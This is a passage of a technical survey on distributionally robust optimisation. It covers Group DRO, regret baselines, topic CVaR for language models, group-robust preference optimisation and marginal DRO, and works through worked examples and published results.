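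Some researchers had found that last-layer retraining helps even when nobody deliberately balances the groups, which suggested that something other than balance explained the gains. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte et al., 2025) tested this on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. Retraining on held-out data with the same group proportions as the training data brought no improvement over ordinary training, while retraining on better-balanced data raised worst-group accuracy sharply. The paper argues that two methods that do not use group labels also succeed because they balance the groups indirectly. Together with the results for balanced sampling, this suggests that much of the benefit on the image benchmarks comes from balance rather than from an adversary.

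One can also apply Group DRO to the last layer alone. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports experiments from November 2026 in which this raised worst-group accuracy from 51.0% with ordinary training to 65.4% on Waterbirds, and from 41.6% to 75.7% on CelebA. These results are still far below the 91.4% and 88.9% published for Group DRO on the full network. Part of the shortfall may come from the set-up, since the last-layer experiments used a different evaluation set and features from a deliberately simple training run.

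### Language models that learn from preferences

Developers often adapt a language model to human preferences with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). The training data are prompts $x$, each with a response $y_w$ that someone preferred and a response $y_l$ that they rejected. With $\pi$ for the model's probabilities and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for those of the model before this training, the loss is

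$$\ell = \log\big(1 + e^{-\beta h}\big), \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

where $\beta$ is a scaling constant. This is the logistic loss with margin $\beta h$, so Group DRO carries over directly once the examples have groups, such as the countries of the people who gave the preferences.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) made this extension. Its algorithm is close to that of Sagawa and colleagues, but it samples groups in proportion to their size and divides each loss by the group's share to compensate. It also adds the group to the prompt, so the model can give different answers for different countries, which a Waterbirds classifier cannot do for different backgrounds.

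In simulations with two groups, Ramesh and colleagues varied the groups' sizes and preferences separately. When only the sizes differed, weighting examples by the inverse of group size came close to Group DRO. When the groups were equally large but had different preferences, that weighting was identical to ordinary training, but Group DRO still lowered the worst group's loss.

They then trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a variant of DPO with a squared loss. Over five runs, the robust version had a lower loss and a higher accuracy on the worst country. It gave extra weight to two countries on which the model had done badly from the start. If the groups are numbered in the order in which the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan supplied the most data, so balancing by size would have lowered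 its weight instead of raising it. Ramesh and colleagues expect little benefit when groups are equally large and equally difficult, and they warn that the worst-case objective may be too conservative and reduce average performance.

Jian and Yang (October 2026) report a less encouraging comparison in *TPO*. They clustered preference data into six groups and changed the mix of groups at test time, which is the shift Group DRO is meant for. They measured accuracy as how often a model ranked the preferred response first. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, worst-group accuracy was 76.2% for ordinary DPO and 76.8% for a version with robust group weights. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, both scored 83.4%. Protecting the Qwen model against small changes to the prompts, without any group weights, raised worst-group accuracy to 80.4%. Jian and Yang limit how far the group weights can move, so their version may be milder than full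 Group DRO. Their clusters also group similar text and may not differ in what people prefer.

### Reinforcement learning on mathematical problems

Researchers have also used group DRO in reinforcement learning that trains language models to reason. In this training, the model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and an update makes the successful attempts more likely. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), where a "group" is a set of attempts at the same problem, not a subpopulation. The method of Ramesh and colleagues is also abbreviated GRPO.

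Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, group problems by how often the model currently solves them. Each group's weight grows exponentially with a smoothed average of its loss. In a small study on MATH, a set of competition problems, the model solved 33.9% of the worst group's problems on the first attempt after standard training, 37.7% after Group DRO with fixed classes of problem, and 39.6% after the paper's version.

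In the main experiments, they trained three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The share of benchmark problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 50.7% to 55.7% for the smallest model, from 56.3% to 63.7% for the middle one and from 62.0% to 67.6% for the largest. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run. They cover all problems together, so they measure average performance, not performance on the worst group.

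The groups are also no longer subpopulations whose proportions might differ at test time, because a problem moves to another group as the model gets better at it. The guarantee for every mixture therefore no longer applies. The weights act more like a curriculum that directs training towards problems the model has not yet mastered. The weights cannot help with a problem on which every attempt fails, because the method learns from differences in outcome between attempts. Panaganti and colleagues obtained almost the same gains by leaving the weights alone and varying the number of attempts per problem, with the same total number of attempts.

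## Groups of unequal difficulty

A group can have a high loss because the model fits it poorly or because no model could predict its outcomes well. Group DRO doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a group whose outcomes are largely random can dominate training. Limiting the adversary to known groups doesn't help, because the noisy group is a real subpopulation and belongs in the uncertainty set.

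*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example. A model must predict a number under squared error, and it can only answer 0.3 or 0.6. The number is always 0.1 in a steady group, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability in a noisy group. The table shows each answer's loss in each group and how much that loss exceeds the loss of the better answer for that group.

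| Answer | Loss, steady group | Loss, noisy group | Worst loss | Excess, steady group | Excess, noisy group | Worst excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

Group DRO picks 0.6, which lowers the loss by 0.03 in the noisy group and raises it by 0.21 in the steady one. Most of the noisy group's loss is the variance of a fair coin, 0.25, which no prediction can remove. If the model could predict any number, Group DRO would pick 0.5, the best prediction for the noisy group alone.

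The usual remedy is to measure each group against the best that the model class can do for it:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ R_g(\theta) - R_g^* \right\}, \qquad R_g^* = \min_{\theta'} R_g(\theta').$$

The difference is the group's *excess risk*, or *regret*. If the answer can be any number, minimizing this objective gives 0.3, which does 0.04 worse in each group than that group's best answer. Like the size adjustment of Sagawa and colleagues, the subtraction would change nothing in ordinary training, but it changes which group the adversary picks.

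The guarantee for mixtures carries over. The excess risk under a mixture with weights $q$ is

$$\max_{\theta'} \sum_g q_g \big( R_g(\theta) - R_g(\theta') \big).$$

This is a maximum of functions linear in $q$, so it is convex in $q$ and reaches its highest value when all the weight is on one group. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025) prove this result for regression in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*. They also show that if the model class contains each group's true regression function $f_g$, the excess squared error of a model $f$ on group $g$ is $\mathbb{E}_g[(f_g(X) - f(X))^2]$, which has no noise term.

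### Topic CVaR

In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) encountered unequal difficulty when they trained language models on mixed text. Such a model assigns a probability $p_\theta(x)$ to each sentence $x$, and the standard loss is $-\log p_\theta(x)$. Researchers usually report *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per word. A perplexity of 32 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 32 equally likely words.

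Adding newswire to the training text made a language model worse at predicting Yelp reviews. A model trained only on reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. When the same number of reviews made up 10% of the training text and newswire the other 90%, perplexity on reviews rose to 43.

CVaR over single sentences looks like a natural defence, but the hardest sentences in a corpus are often not valid sentences at all. Oren and colleagues therefore limit the adversary to mixtures of topics. If $p(z)$ is the share of topic $z$ in the training data, the adversary may choose any topic shares $q(z)$ with $q(z) \le p(z)/\alpha$. They also replace the loss with a *baselined loss*,

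$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p_\theta(x),$$

where $p(x \mid z)$ is the true distribution of sentences in the topic. Its average over a topic is the KL divergence from the topic's distribution to the model's, which is zero only if the model matches the topic perfectly.

They illustrate both changes with a corpus of six possible sentences, two from reviews and four from news. Reviews make up 10% of the corpus, and one sentence is ungrammatical and extremely rare. To put numbers on this, suppose that the two reviews are equally common, that the ungrammatical sentence counts as news, and that the other three news sentences are equally common. The best possible loss is then $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ on reviews and about $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ on news. With a small enough $\alpha$, the four objectives give these models:

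| Training objective | Probability of reviews | Probability of news | Loss, reviews | Loss, news | Excess, reviews | Excess, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10% | 90% | 3.00 | 1.20 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| CVaR over sentences | 33% | 67% | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| CVaR over topics, ordinary loss | 40% | 60% | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| CVaR over topics, baselined loss | 50% | 50% | 1.39 | 1.79 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

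CVaR over sentences gives every sentence a probability of one sixth, including the ungrammatical one. Limiting the adversary to topics avoids wasting probability on that sentence, but the ordinary loss still gives news more weight because news is less predictable. The baselined loss gives both topics the same weight.

The bias towards news looks mild here only because the topics are tiny. When two topics share no sentences, their losses are equal only if the model gives the harder topic $e^{\Delta}$ times the probability of the easier one, where $\Delta$ is the difference between their best possible losses. A sentence's loss is the sum of the losses on its words, so a difference of 10 is quite possible in real text, and the easier topic would then receive less than 1/20,000 of the probability. Oren and colleagues found that without the baseline their models focused almost entirely on difficult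 topics such as long news stories.

### Topics, baselines and the online algorithm

The modeller has to find the topics. Oren and colleagues did this with *latent Dirichlet allocation*, a statistical model that treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a distribution over words. They assigned each sentence to the topic with the highest total probability over the sentence's words, and chose ten topics because this gave stable clusters of similar sentences.

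The true distribution $p(x \mid z)$ is also unknown, but the adversary needs only its average log-probability in each topic. They estimated this by fitting a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it, to each topic. A bigram model is far weaker than the Transformer they were training, so its estimates are too low. If they are too low by the same amount in every topic, the adversary's choice is unaffected, because adding a constant to all the baselines doesn't change it. The error is probably larger on topics with long sentences, so the correction is only approximate.

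Each training step then works as follows:

1. Draw a sentence and update the running estimates of its topic's share and average baselined loss.
2. Assign probabilities to the topics as in ordinary CVaR, highest average loss first, with a maximum of $p(z)/\alpha$ each.
3. Take a gradient step on the sentence, scaled by $q(z)/p(z)$.

Suppose three topics make up 20%, 70% and 10% of the data and have average losses of 40, 30 and 60. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the smallest topic has the highest loss and receives its maximum weight, 0.5. The 20% topic has the next highest loss and could receive a weight of up to 1, but only 0.5 remains. The largest topic gets nothing. Gradient steps are therefore scaled by 5 for the smallest topic, 2.5 for the 20% topic and 0 for the largest.

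Training was unstable at small $\alpha$, so Oren and colleagues never set $\alpha$ below 0.2. They also kept every scale factor at 0.1 or more and gave recent losses more weight in the averages. With $\alpha$ at least 0.2, a topic with 10% of the data can get at most half of the weight. In the experiments with 10% reviews, the test set contained only reviews, so the formal guarantee didn't cover it.

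### Experiments on reviews and news

Every training set contained 500,000 sentences from Yelp reviews and a varying amount of news, and the test set contained only new Yelp sentences. With no news, topic CVaR and ordinary training performed equally well when $\alpha$ was 1. Adding news until reviews made up 70% of the training set lowered perplexity slightly. Ordinary training deteriorated quickly once reviews fell below 40%. At 10% reviews, topic CVaR's perplexity was 5.5 points lower than ordinary training's, about half of the 11-point increase caused by the added news. Topic CVaR performed nearly as well as a version that used each sentence's true source instead of inferred topics.

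The damage to ordinary training may come partly from too little training on reviews. Oren and colleagues describe a single schedule of 30,000 steps, and under a fixed schedule a model sees each review a tenth as often when reviews make up a tenth of the data as when they make up all of it. Topic CVaR partly makes up for this by taking larger steps on reviews. Stopping ordinary training at its best point on Yelp validation data did not help much, but early stopping cannot correct for training that is too short.

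Both changes to standard CVaR, the topics and the baseline, improved the results. Without topics, perplexity exceeded 80 at $\alpha = 0.2$ for every mixture, far worse than training without CVaR. Oren and colleagues attribute this to the worst cases, which consisted of disfluent sentences and resembled no real test set. Without the baseline, the model's performance fell more as reviews became rarer.

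A badly chosen $\alpha$ raised perplexity by 2 to 3 points. For example, when the training data contained only reviews, so that there was no shift to guard against, an overly cautious $\alpha$ of 0.2 raised perplexity by about 2 points over ordinary training. When reviews made up 10% of the training data, every $\alpha$ tested gave lower perplexity than ordinary training.

Topic CVaR also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor. These reviews break the subpopulation assumption because they often mention rooms and locations, while restaurant reviews mention food. Training a model to do well on restaurant reviews evidently also helps it on hotel reviews, but no bound guarantees this, and it might not have helped on text less similar to restaurant reviews.

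The improvement on Yelp was uneven too. Topic CVaR gave higher probabilities to typical sentences about food and service, while ordinary training did better on reviews that described accidents or locations, which read more like news.

### The assumption that losses are comparable

A more general version of the objective gives each group a *calibration constant* $r_g$:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ R_g(\theta) - r_g \right\}.$$

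Plain Group DRO makes all the constants $r_g$ equal, topic CVaR uses the estimated entropy of each topic, and the size adjustment of Sagawa and colleagues uses $r_g = -C/\sqrt{n_g}$. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, point out that equal constants make sense only if the groups are about equally difficult. If one group's data came from bad cameras, plain Group DRO may do slightly better on that group but much worse on all the others.

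Their main result connects worst-case training with ordinary training on a mixture of the groups. Suppose there are finitely many groups, every $R_g$ is differentiable, and $\theta^*$ is a local minimum of the worst-case objective, whatever its constants. Then the risk on some mixture of the groups has zero gradient at $\theta^*$. If no weighted average of the groups' gradients at $\theta^*$ were zero, some direction would lower the risk in every group at once. A small step in that direction would lower the maximum, so $\theta^*$ would not be a local minimum.

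With convex losses, $\theta^*$ also minimises the mixture's risk, as Sagawa and colleagues had found, but without convexity it may not. Słowik and Bottou's counterexample has one parameter $w$ and two groups with losses $\tanh(1+w)$ and $\tanh(1-w)$, plus a tiny term that keeps $w$ finite. The worst-case solution is $w = 0$, where both losses are 0.76. With equal weights, this point is a local maximum of the average loss, which falls to about 0.12 at $w = 2$, where the two losses are about 1.00 and −0.76. Training on the mixture would therefore move $w$ away from the robust solution. Słowik and Bottou believe such cases largely disappear in very large networks, but say this needs more evidence.

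The converse holds without convexity. If $\theta^*$ is a local minimum of the risk on any mixture of the groups, it is also a local minimum of the worst-case objective with $r_g = R_g(\theta^*)$. With these constants, the difference $R_g(\theta^*) - r_g$ is zero for every group, so a nearby model with a lower maximum difference would have lower risk in every group. It would then also have lower risk on the mixture, which contradicts $\theta^*$ being a local minimum there.

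The converse also holds, at least locally, because the training distribution is itself a mixture. A model from ordinary training that neglects a minority also solves a worst-case problem, with constants that allow a high loss on that minority. Calling a model "distributionally robust" therefore means little without stating the constants. In an earlier version, *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, Słowik and Bottou (2021) argue that constants are still easier to choose than mixture weights, because each group's best achievable loss provides a reference point.

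In one example of plain Group DRO, a linear classifier is trained on a majority and a minority that need different decision boundaries. Ordinary training classified 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly, while Group DRO classified 83% and 82% correctly. Group DRO raised the unweighted average of the two groups from 77.5% to 82.5%, but it lowers overall accuracy if the majority makes up more than about 63% of the data. Whether this trade-off is right depends on what the constants should have been.

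### Finding the mixture

Słowik and Bottou prove that a suitable mixture exists but do not identify it. *MixMax* (Thudi and Maddison, 2024) shows how to find it if the model can represent any bounded function. For a finite number of groups and a bounded loss that is convex in the prediction, the right mixture is the one whose best possible model has the highest loss. With cross-entropy or squared error, the best model for that mixture solves Group DRO.

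For cross-entropy, the lowest achievable loss on a mixture is the average entropy of the label given the input, and for squared error it is the average variance. Both are concave in the mixture weights, so the search has no misleading local maxima even when training the network itself does. MixMax has three steps:

1. Train a separate model $f_g$ on each group.
2. For given weights $\lambda_g$, combine these models into the best predictor for the mixture, $f_\lambda(x) = \sum_g \lambda_g p_g(x) f_g(x) \big/ \sum_g \lambda_g p_g(x)$, where $p_g(x)$ is how common the input is in group $g$.
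3. Raise the loss of $f_\lambda$ on the mixture by adjusting the weights, and repeat until they settle.

The user can then train a new model on the mixture or keep the combined one.

The theorem also shows why noisy groups dominate, since group DRO selects the mixture with the most unavoidable loss. Suppose all patients at two clinics have the same symptoms, but 90% are ill at the first clinic and 50% at the second. The mixture with the most unavoidable loss is the second clinic alone, so group DRO predicts a probability of illness of 0.5 for everyone. The cross-entropy is then 0.69 at both clinics, although 0.33 is achievable at the first. If we subtract each clinic's lowest achievable loss from its loss, the weights become 54% and 46% respectively, the prediction is 0.72, and each clinic's loss is only 0.10 above its lowest.

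Thudi and Maddison did not use baselines in their experiments. They tested MixMax with XGBoost, a method that builds ensembles of decision trees, on tables of income data and of face attributes. MixMax matched or beat training on balanced data in every setting. The largest gains in worst-group accuracy were 1.6 points on the income data and 3.2 points on the face attributes. Gains were larger where separate models for each group had shown more room for improvement. On short artificial sequences, MixMax also found better mixtures than Group DRO's average weights. These comparisons are slightly optimistic because Thudi and Maddison chose each method's settings using its test results.

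The main practical obstacle is estimating $p_g(x)$, how common input $x$ is in group $g$. The method needs this estimate if the groups have different inputs, and it is very hard to obtain for images. Language models that generate text without a prompt avoid the problem because they have no inputs.

### Estimating the best achievable loss

Computing excess risk requires an estimate of $R_g^*$ for every group. Agarwal and Zhang obtain these estimates by fitting a model to each distribution in the uncertainty set, using the training sample. They prove that the learned model's excess risk on every distribution is at most the best possible worst-case excess risk plus an error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ examples. With squared error and a convex class of models, the error term improves to order $1/n$. Group DRO cannot match that rate for its own objective, because the measured loss of a noisy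 group fluctuates with the noise in the sample. Most of this noise cancels in the excess risk, since the model and the baseline are evaluated on the same examples.

Their algorithm takes a lot of computation because it solves a full training problem in every round and may need about $n^2$ rounds. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, instead train an extra model for each group alongside the shared model. At each step they compare the two models' losses on the same fresh example. For convex losses, the error after $t$ steps with $m$ groups is of order $\sqrt{(\log m)/t}$, up to logarithmic factors in $t$, which is nearly the best possible. They note that Oren and colleagues used a simpler version of this idea, with baselines fitted before the main training.

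Regret objectives suit medical data, where some groups are harder to predict than others for obvious reasons. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) applies one to data on kidney transplants from hundreds of centres. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) groups patients by which tests they have had. If two groups come from the same population and one has had additional tests, the best achievable loss for that group cannot be higher, provided the model can ignore the extra results. The system lowered the worst group's loss by up to 79% compared with existing methods, but it also shares information between groups, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the regret baselines.

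### How a baseline can hide a badly served group

If a neglected group's baseline is estimated too high, the group looks well served. Konti and colleagues guard against this by estimating each baseline on held-out patients and lowering it by a margin for sampling error. The margin is larger for small groups, so it shifts training towards them, much like the size adjustment in Group DRO. However, they fit each group's baseline models only to that group's patients. A small group's baseline may therefore be too high because its models had little data, and the margin does not correct for that. Słowik and Bottou suggest adding data from the other groups, with a lower weight, when estimating what is achievable for a small group.

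Even when the baselines are correct, subtracting them can hide errors that better data would prevent. Suppose the best achievable error rate of a speech recogniser is 5% for most speakers and 30% for speakers with a certain accent. A model with error rates of 9% and 33% has excesses of 4 and 3 points, so the adversary puts more weight on the majority. This is sensible if the recordings of the accent are unavoidably noisy. But if the developers collected too few of them, subtracting the baseline sets a lower standard for these speakers because of a fault in the data. The same could happen with data from a hospital that orders fewer tests for poorer patients.

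Słowik and Bottou therefore advise developers to check the best achievable loss on each group before using DRO. If that loss is unacceptable for some group, worst-case training cannot help, because no shared model can do better on a group than the best model for that group alone. The developers should then collect better data or change the model.

Baselines can also be too demanding. Agarwal and Zhang describe three models with losses of (0, 1), (0.5, 0.9) and, say, (0.51, 0.4) on two groups. The lowest achievable losses on the groups are 0 and 0.4, and the models' largest excesses over these baselines are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.51 respectively. Minimising regret therefore selects the second model, although its loss is only 0.01 lower than the third's on the first group and 0.5 higher on the second. The baseline of 0 comes from a model that fails completely on the other group, so it is a poor guide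 to what a shared model could achieve. Group DRO selects the third model, which Agarwal and Zhang call arguably the right choice.

### Averaging over the worst groups

Another way to limit the influence of a noisy group is to minimise the average loss of the $k$ worst groups. Soma and colleagues treat this as DRO with each group's weight capped at $1/k$. They recommend it when an algorithm has generated the groups and a few may be outliers.

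Suppose one of ten groups has a loss of 0.7 under every model and the others stay below that. Every model then scores 0.7 under Group DRO, so the objective gives no basis for choosing between them. With $k = 2$, the score is the average of 0.7 and the next-highest loss, so training improves the next-worst group. This requires no estimate of the loss achievable on each group. Topic CVaR also caps the weights, but in proportion to group size. At $\alpha = 0.2$, a topic with 1% of the data can receive at most 5% of the weight, compared with 50% when $k = 2$.

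Soma and colleagues also consider a graded version, which ranks the groups from highest to lowest loss and gives each rank a fixed weight that is no larger than the weight of the rank above. Group DRO puts all the weight on the top rank, and equal weights give the plain average over groups.

Choosing $k$ requires guessing how many groups the model cannot improve on. If there are two and $k = 2$, they receive all the weight and training stalls as before. If there are none, a neglected group receives only half of the weight when $k = 2$, and a tenth when $k = 10$. A cap needs no baseline because it treats noisy and neglected groups alike, but for the same reason it cannot identify which of them should get more weight.

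## Unknown subpopulations above a minimum size

Group DRO and its variants need a group label for every training example, but often nobody has recorded these labels. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) gives the example of US lenders, who may ask applicants about race only to show that they comply with anti-discrimination rules. A modeller without group labels can still assume that the test population is a subpopulation making up at least a share $\alpha$ of the training population.

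### What a minimum size guarantees

In *joint DRO*, the adversary may pick any such part of the data, choosing inputs and labels together. The worst-case risk is CVaR at level $\alpha$, which caps every weight at $1/\alpha$. Every group that makes up at least $\alpha$ of the data is one of the permitted parts, so its risk cannot exceed the CVaR. This bound holds for all such groups at once, even if they overlap or nobody has identified them.

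*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses a Pearson ball for the same purpose. If the smallest group has a share $\alpha$ of at most one half, a radius of $(1/\alpha - 1)^2$ is enough to cover every group. For a 10% group this radius is 81, but a radius of 9 is enough. The group's weights are at most $1/\alpha$ and average to 1, so their average square is at most $1/\alpha$ and the Pearson divergence is at most $1/\alpha - 1$. For classifier A, the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ equals the minority's risk of 0.5, but the worst-case risk is 0.70 over a Pearson ball of radius 9 and 1 over a ball of radius 81.

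Hashimoto and colleagues were worried about groups that shrink because a model serves them badly. Suppose half of a service's users want the answer −1 and half want 1, the loss is squared error, and a share $e^{-\text{loss}}$ of each group stays. Ordinary training gives the answer 0, so both groups have the same loss. If chance raises one group to 60%, the answer moves to 0.2, and 53% of the larger group stay but only 24% of the smaller one. Hashimoto and colleagues show that the even split is unstable even if equal numbers of new users keep joining each group. Minimizing CVaR at any level up to 40% would still give 0, because moving the answer towards either group raises the other's loss.

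Duchi and Namkoong prove that joint DRO can find the Group DRO solution without group labels in some simple cases. Suppose 90% of the observations scatter around 0 and 10% around 1, with the same normal noise. Under squared error, ordinary training predicts 0.1. As $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, the CVaR solution approaches 0.5, which is equally far from both groups. They prove a similar result for linear regression where the groups have different noise levels, but the worst group's loss then includes its noise, so a noisy group can dominate just as it does in Group DRO.

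The minimum size limits how few examples the adversary can pick, but the adversary can still pick them individually. The method therefore still allows free reweighting and has the same problems. It tends to put more weight on mislabeled examples and, under the 0-1 loss, to rank classifiers exactly as ordinary training does.

### Choosing subpopulations by their inputs

Duchi and colleagues restrict the adversary further. In *marginal DRO*, a subpopulation is a part of the distribution of inputs, and the distribution of labels given the input, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. For example, the adversary may concentrate on older patients, but not on just those whose outcomes the model happened to predict badly.

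An example's weight can now depend only on its input, so write it as $r(x)$, with $0 \le r(x) \le 1/\alpha$ and an average of 1. Averaging over the labels first gives

$$\mathbb{E}[r(X)\,\ell] = \mathbb{E}\big[r(X)\, m_\theta(X)\big], \qquad m_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid X = x].$$

The function $m_\theta$ is the *conditional risk*, the model's expected loss at a given input. The adversary's problem is the same as in ordinary CVaR, with $m_\theta(X)$ in place of the loss, so the dual formula carries over:

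$$\sup_{r}\, \mathbb{E}[r(X)\, m_\theta(X)] = \min_\eta \left\{ \eta + \frac1\alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[(m_\theta(X) - \eta)_+\big] \right\}.$$

The marginal CVaR never exceeds the joint CVaR, because the joint adversary could use the same weights. The dual formula also shows this, since $(a)_+$ is convex and $(m_\theta(x) - \eta)_+$ is therefore at most the average of $(\ell - \eta)_+$ at $x$. The gap can be large. If random labelling errors make a classifier wrong 10% of the time at every input, its joint CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 1 and its marginal CVaR is 0.1.

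If the input determines the label, the conditional risk equals the loss, so the restriction has no effect. Marginal DRO is also unnecessary for a model that can represent any function and has unlimited data, because with $P(Y \mid X)$ fixed, ordinary training already finds the best prediction for every input. Marginal DRO can help only if the model is too simple or there is too little data, which is usually the case.

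If the adversary is still too strong, the modeller can let the weights depend on only some of the inputs, such as the country where someone took a photograph. The conditional risk is then the average loss in each country. Letting the weights depend only on the topic gives the uncertainty set of topic CVaR.

### A noisy majority and a quiet minority

Duchi and colleagues illustrate the two adversaries with a small regression problem. For 15% of the examples, $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the target is exactly $|x|$. For the other 85%, $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the target is $|x|$ plus standard normal noise. The model must be a line through the origin, $\theta x$, and the loss is the absolute error. The best slope is 1 on the right and −1 on the left, so no single slope is best on both sides.

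On the left, the conditional risk is $|x|(1+\theta)$ for the slopes considered here. On the right, it is the mean absolute value of a normal variable with mean $(1-\theta)x$, and is at least $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$. The table follows from these formulas with $\alpha = 0.15$.

| Slope | Loss, left | Loss, right | Average loss | Joint CVaR | Marginal CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 2.09 | 1.11 |
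| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 1.86 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 1.89 | 1.16 |

For the line with slope 0.7, the joint adversary picks the examples with an error above about 1.5. Of these, 86% are right-hand points with unusually large noise and 14% are left-hand points, slightly less than their share of the data. The marginal adversary cannot select on the noise in individual examples, so it picks the inputs below about −0.49 and above about 0.91, where the line fits worst. About half of its selection comes from the left.

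The line with the lowest average loss has a slope of about 0.67. Joint DRO raises the slope to about 0.72, which is slightly worse for the minority, and marginal DRO lowers it to just under 0.4. Duchi and colleagues put the slope from ordinary training at 1, but that is the best slope for the right-hand points alone. They describe a slope near 0 as the most uniform, and the marginal DRO slope comes close to that, falling to about 0.1 as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero.

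Marginal DRO ignores chance variation in individual examples, but noise still affects it. No line can reduce the conditional risk below 0.80 at any input on the right, and this draws the adversary towards the majority. The marginal adversary can therefore favour a region where outcomes are hard to predict, for the same reason that Group DRO favours a noisy group.

### Estimating the conditional risk

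A training set usually contains one label per input, which shows one loss and not the average loss at that input. The simplest solution is to collect more labels. With $n$ inputs and $m$ labels for each, one averages the $m$ losses at every input and computes the CVaR of the averages. For bounded losses, Duchi and colleagues prove that the error for a given model is of order

$$\frac{1}{\alpha\sqrt{\min\{m, n\}}}.$$

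The bound depends on the number of inputs or the number of labels per input, whichever is smaller, so it is no better for a million inputs with ten labels each than for ten inputs with ten labels each. With a single label per input, the estimate is the joint CVaR. Repeated labels are feasible when people annotate images or sentences, but not when the label is a patient's outcome, which occurs only once.

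Without repeated labels for the same input, one can estimate the conditional risk from similar inputs. Duchi and colleagues assume that the conditional risk is smooth, so that it differs between two inputs by at most $L$ times the distance between them. The adversary's weights must then change gradually too. If one of ten nearly identical patients has a high loss, the adversary cannot raise that patient's weight without also raising the weights of the other nine.

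In the version that worked best, training minimises the following objective over the model, $\eta$ and a table of non-negative numbers $B_{ij}$ (leaving out a small technical floor on the bracket):

$$\eta + \frac1\alpha\left[\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\Big(\ell_i - \frac1n\sum_j (B_{ij} - B_{ji}) - \eta\Big)_+^2} \;+\; \frac{\kappa}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert\, B_{ij}\right].$$

$B_{ij}$ is the amount of loss moved from example $i$ to example $j$, with a penalty proportional to the distance between them. An isolated high loss can be spread among its neighbours with little penalty, and it may then no longer exceed $\eta$. When high losses fill a whole region, there are no nearby low-loss examples to move them to, so they remain in the objective. The square makes the objective somewhat more conservative than CVaR, so with enough data it stays above the risk it is meant to bound.

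The constant $\kappa$ is proportional to $L$ and controls how freely losses may move. If $\kappa$ is zero, all the losses even out and the objective is the ordinary average. If $\kappa$ is very large, the losses do not move and the method becomes a form of joint DRO. Choosing $\kappa$ is much like choosing how finely to divide the data into groups.

The theoretical guarantee is weak. With a power $p$ between 1 and 2 in place of the square, and $d$ input features, the error shrinks at the rate

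$$n^{-(p-1)/(d+1)}.$$

For $p = 2$ and ten features, halving the error takes about 2,000 ($2^{11}$) times as much data. A smaller $p$ brings the objective closer to the marginal CVaR but slows convergence further. Duchi and colleagues suspect that this rate is too pessimistic, partly because they can prove a faster rate, $n^{-1/4}$, for the weaker guarantee that the estimate is not too low.

### Hidden confounding

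The assumption that $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same fails if something unmeasured affects the label and differs between subpopulations. Duchi and colleagues give the example of predicting whether an offender will commit another crime. If the model's only input is the type of crime, people of different races who committed the same type of crime may reoffend at different rates because their incomes and places of residence differ.

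Let $C$ stand for the unmeasured variables. Suppose that knowing them would never change the conditional risk by more than $\delta$:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid X] - \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid X, C]\big| \le \delta.$$

Then the worst-case risk over subpopulations defined by both $X$ and $C$ is at most the marginal CVaR plus $\delta$. But $\delta$ can be large. In the earlier example of two clinics with opposite rates of illness, a model that predicts "ill" has an error rate of 18% for the shared symptoms overall and 90% at the second clinic, so $\delta$ is at least 0.72.

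Adding a constant to the bound would not change the trained model, so Duchi and colleagues build $\delta$ into the objective as a fixed penalty, proportional to $\delta$, for moving loss between any two examples. This lets even examples with identical inputs keep different losses. The objective is marginal DRO when $\delta = 0$ and turns into joint DRO as $\delta$ grows. In a simulation with a hidden variable, as the true confounding grew, a larger assumed $\delta$ gave a lower worst-case loss. Joint DRO and ordinary training both did worse. In practice, the right $\delta$ cannot be determined from the data because $C$ is unmeasured.

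### Experiments with marginal DRO
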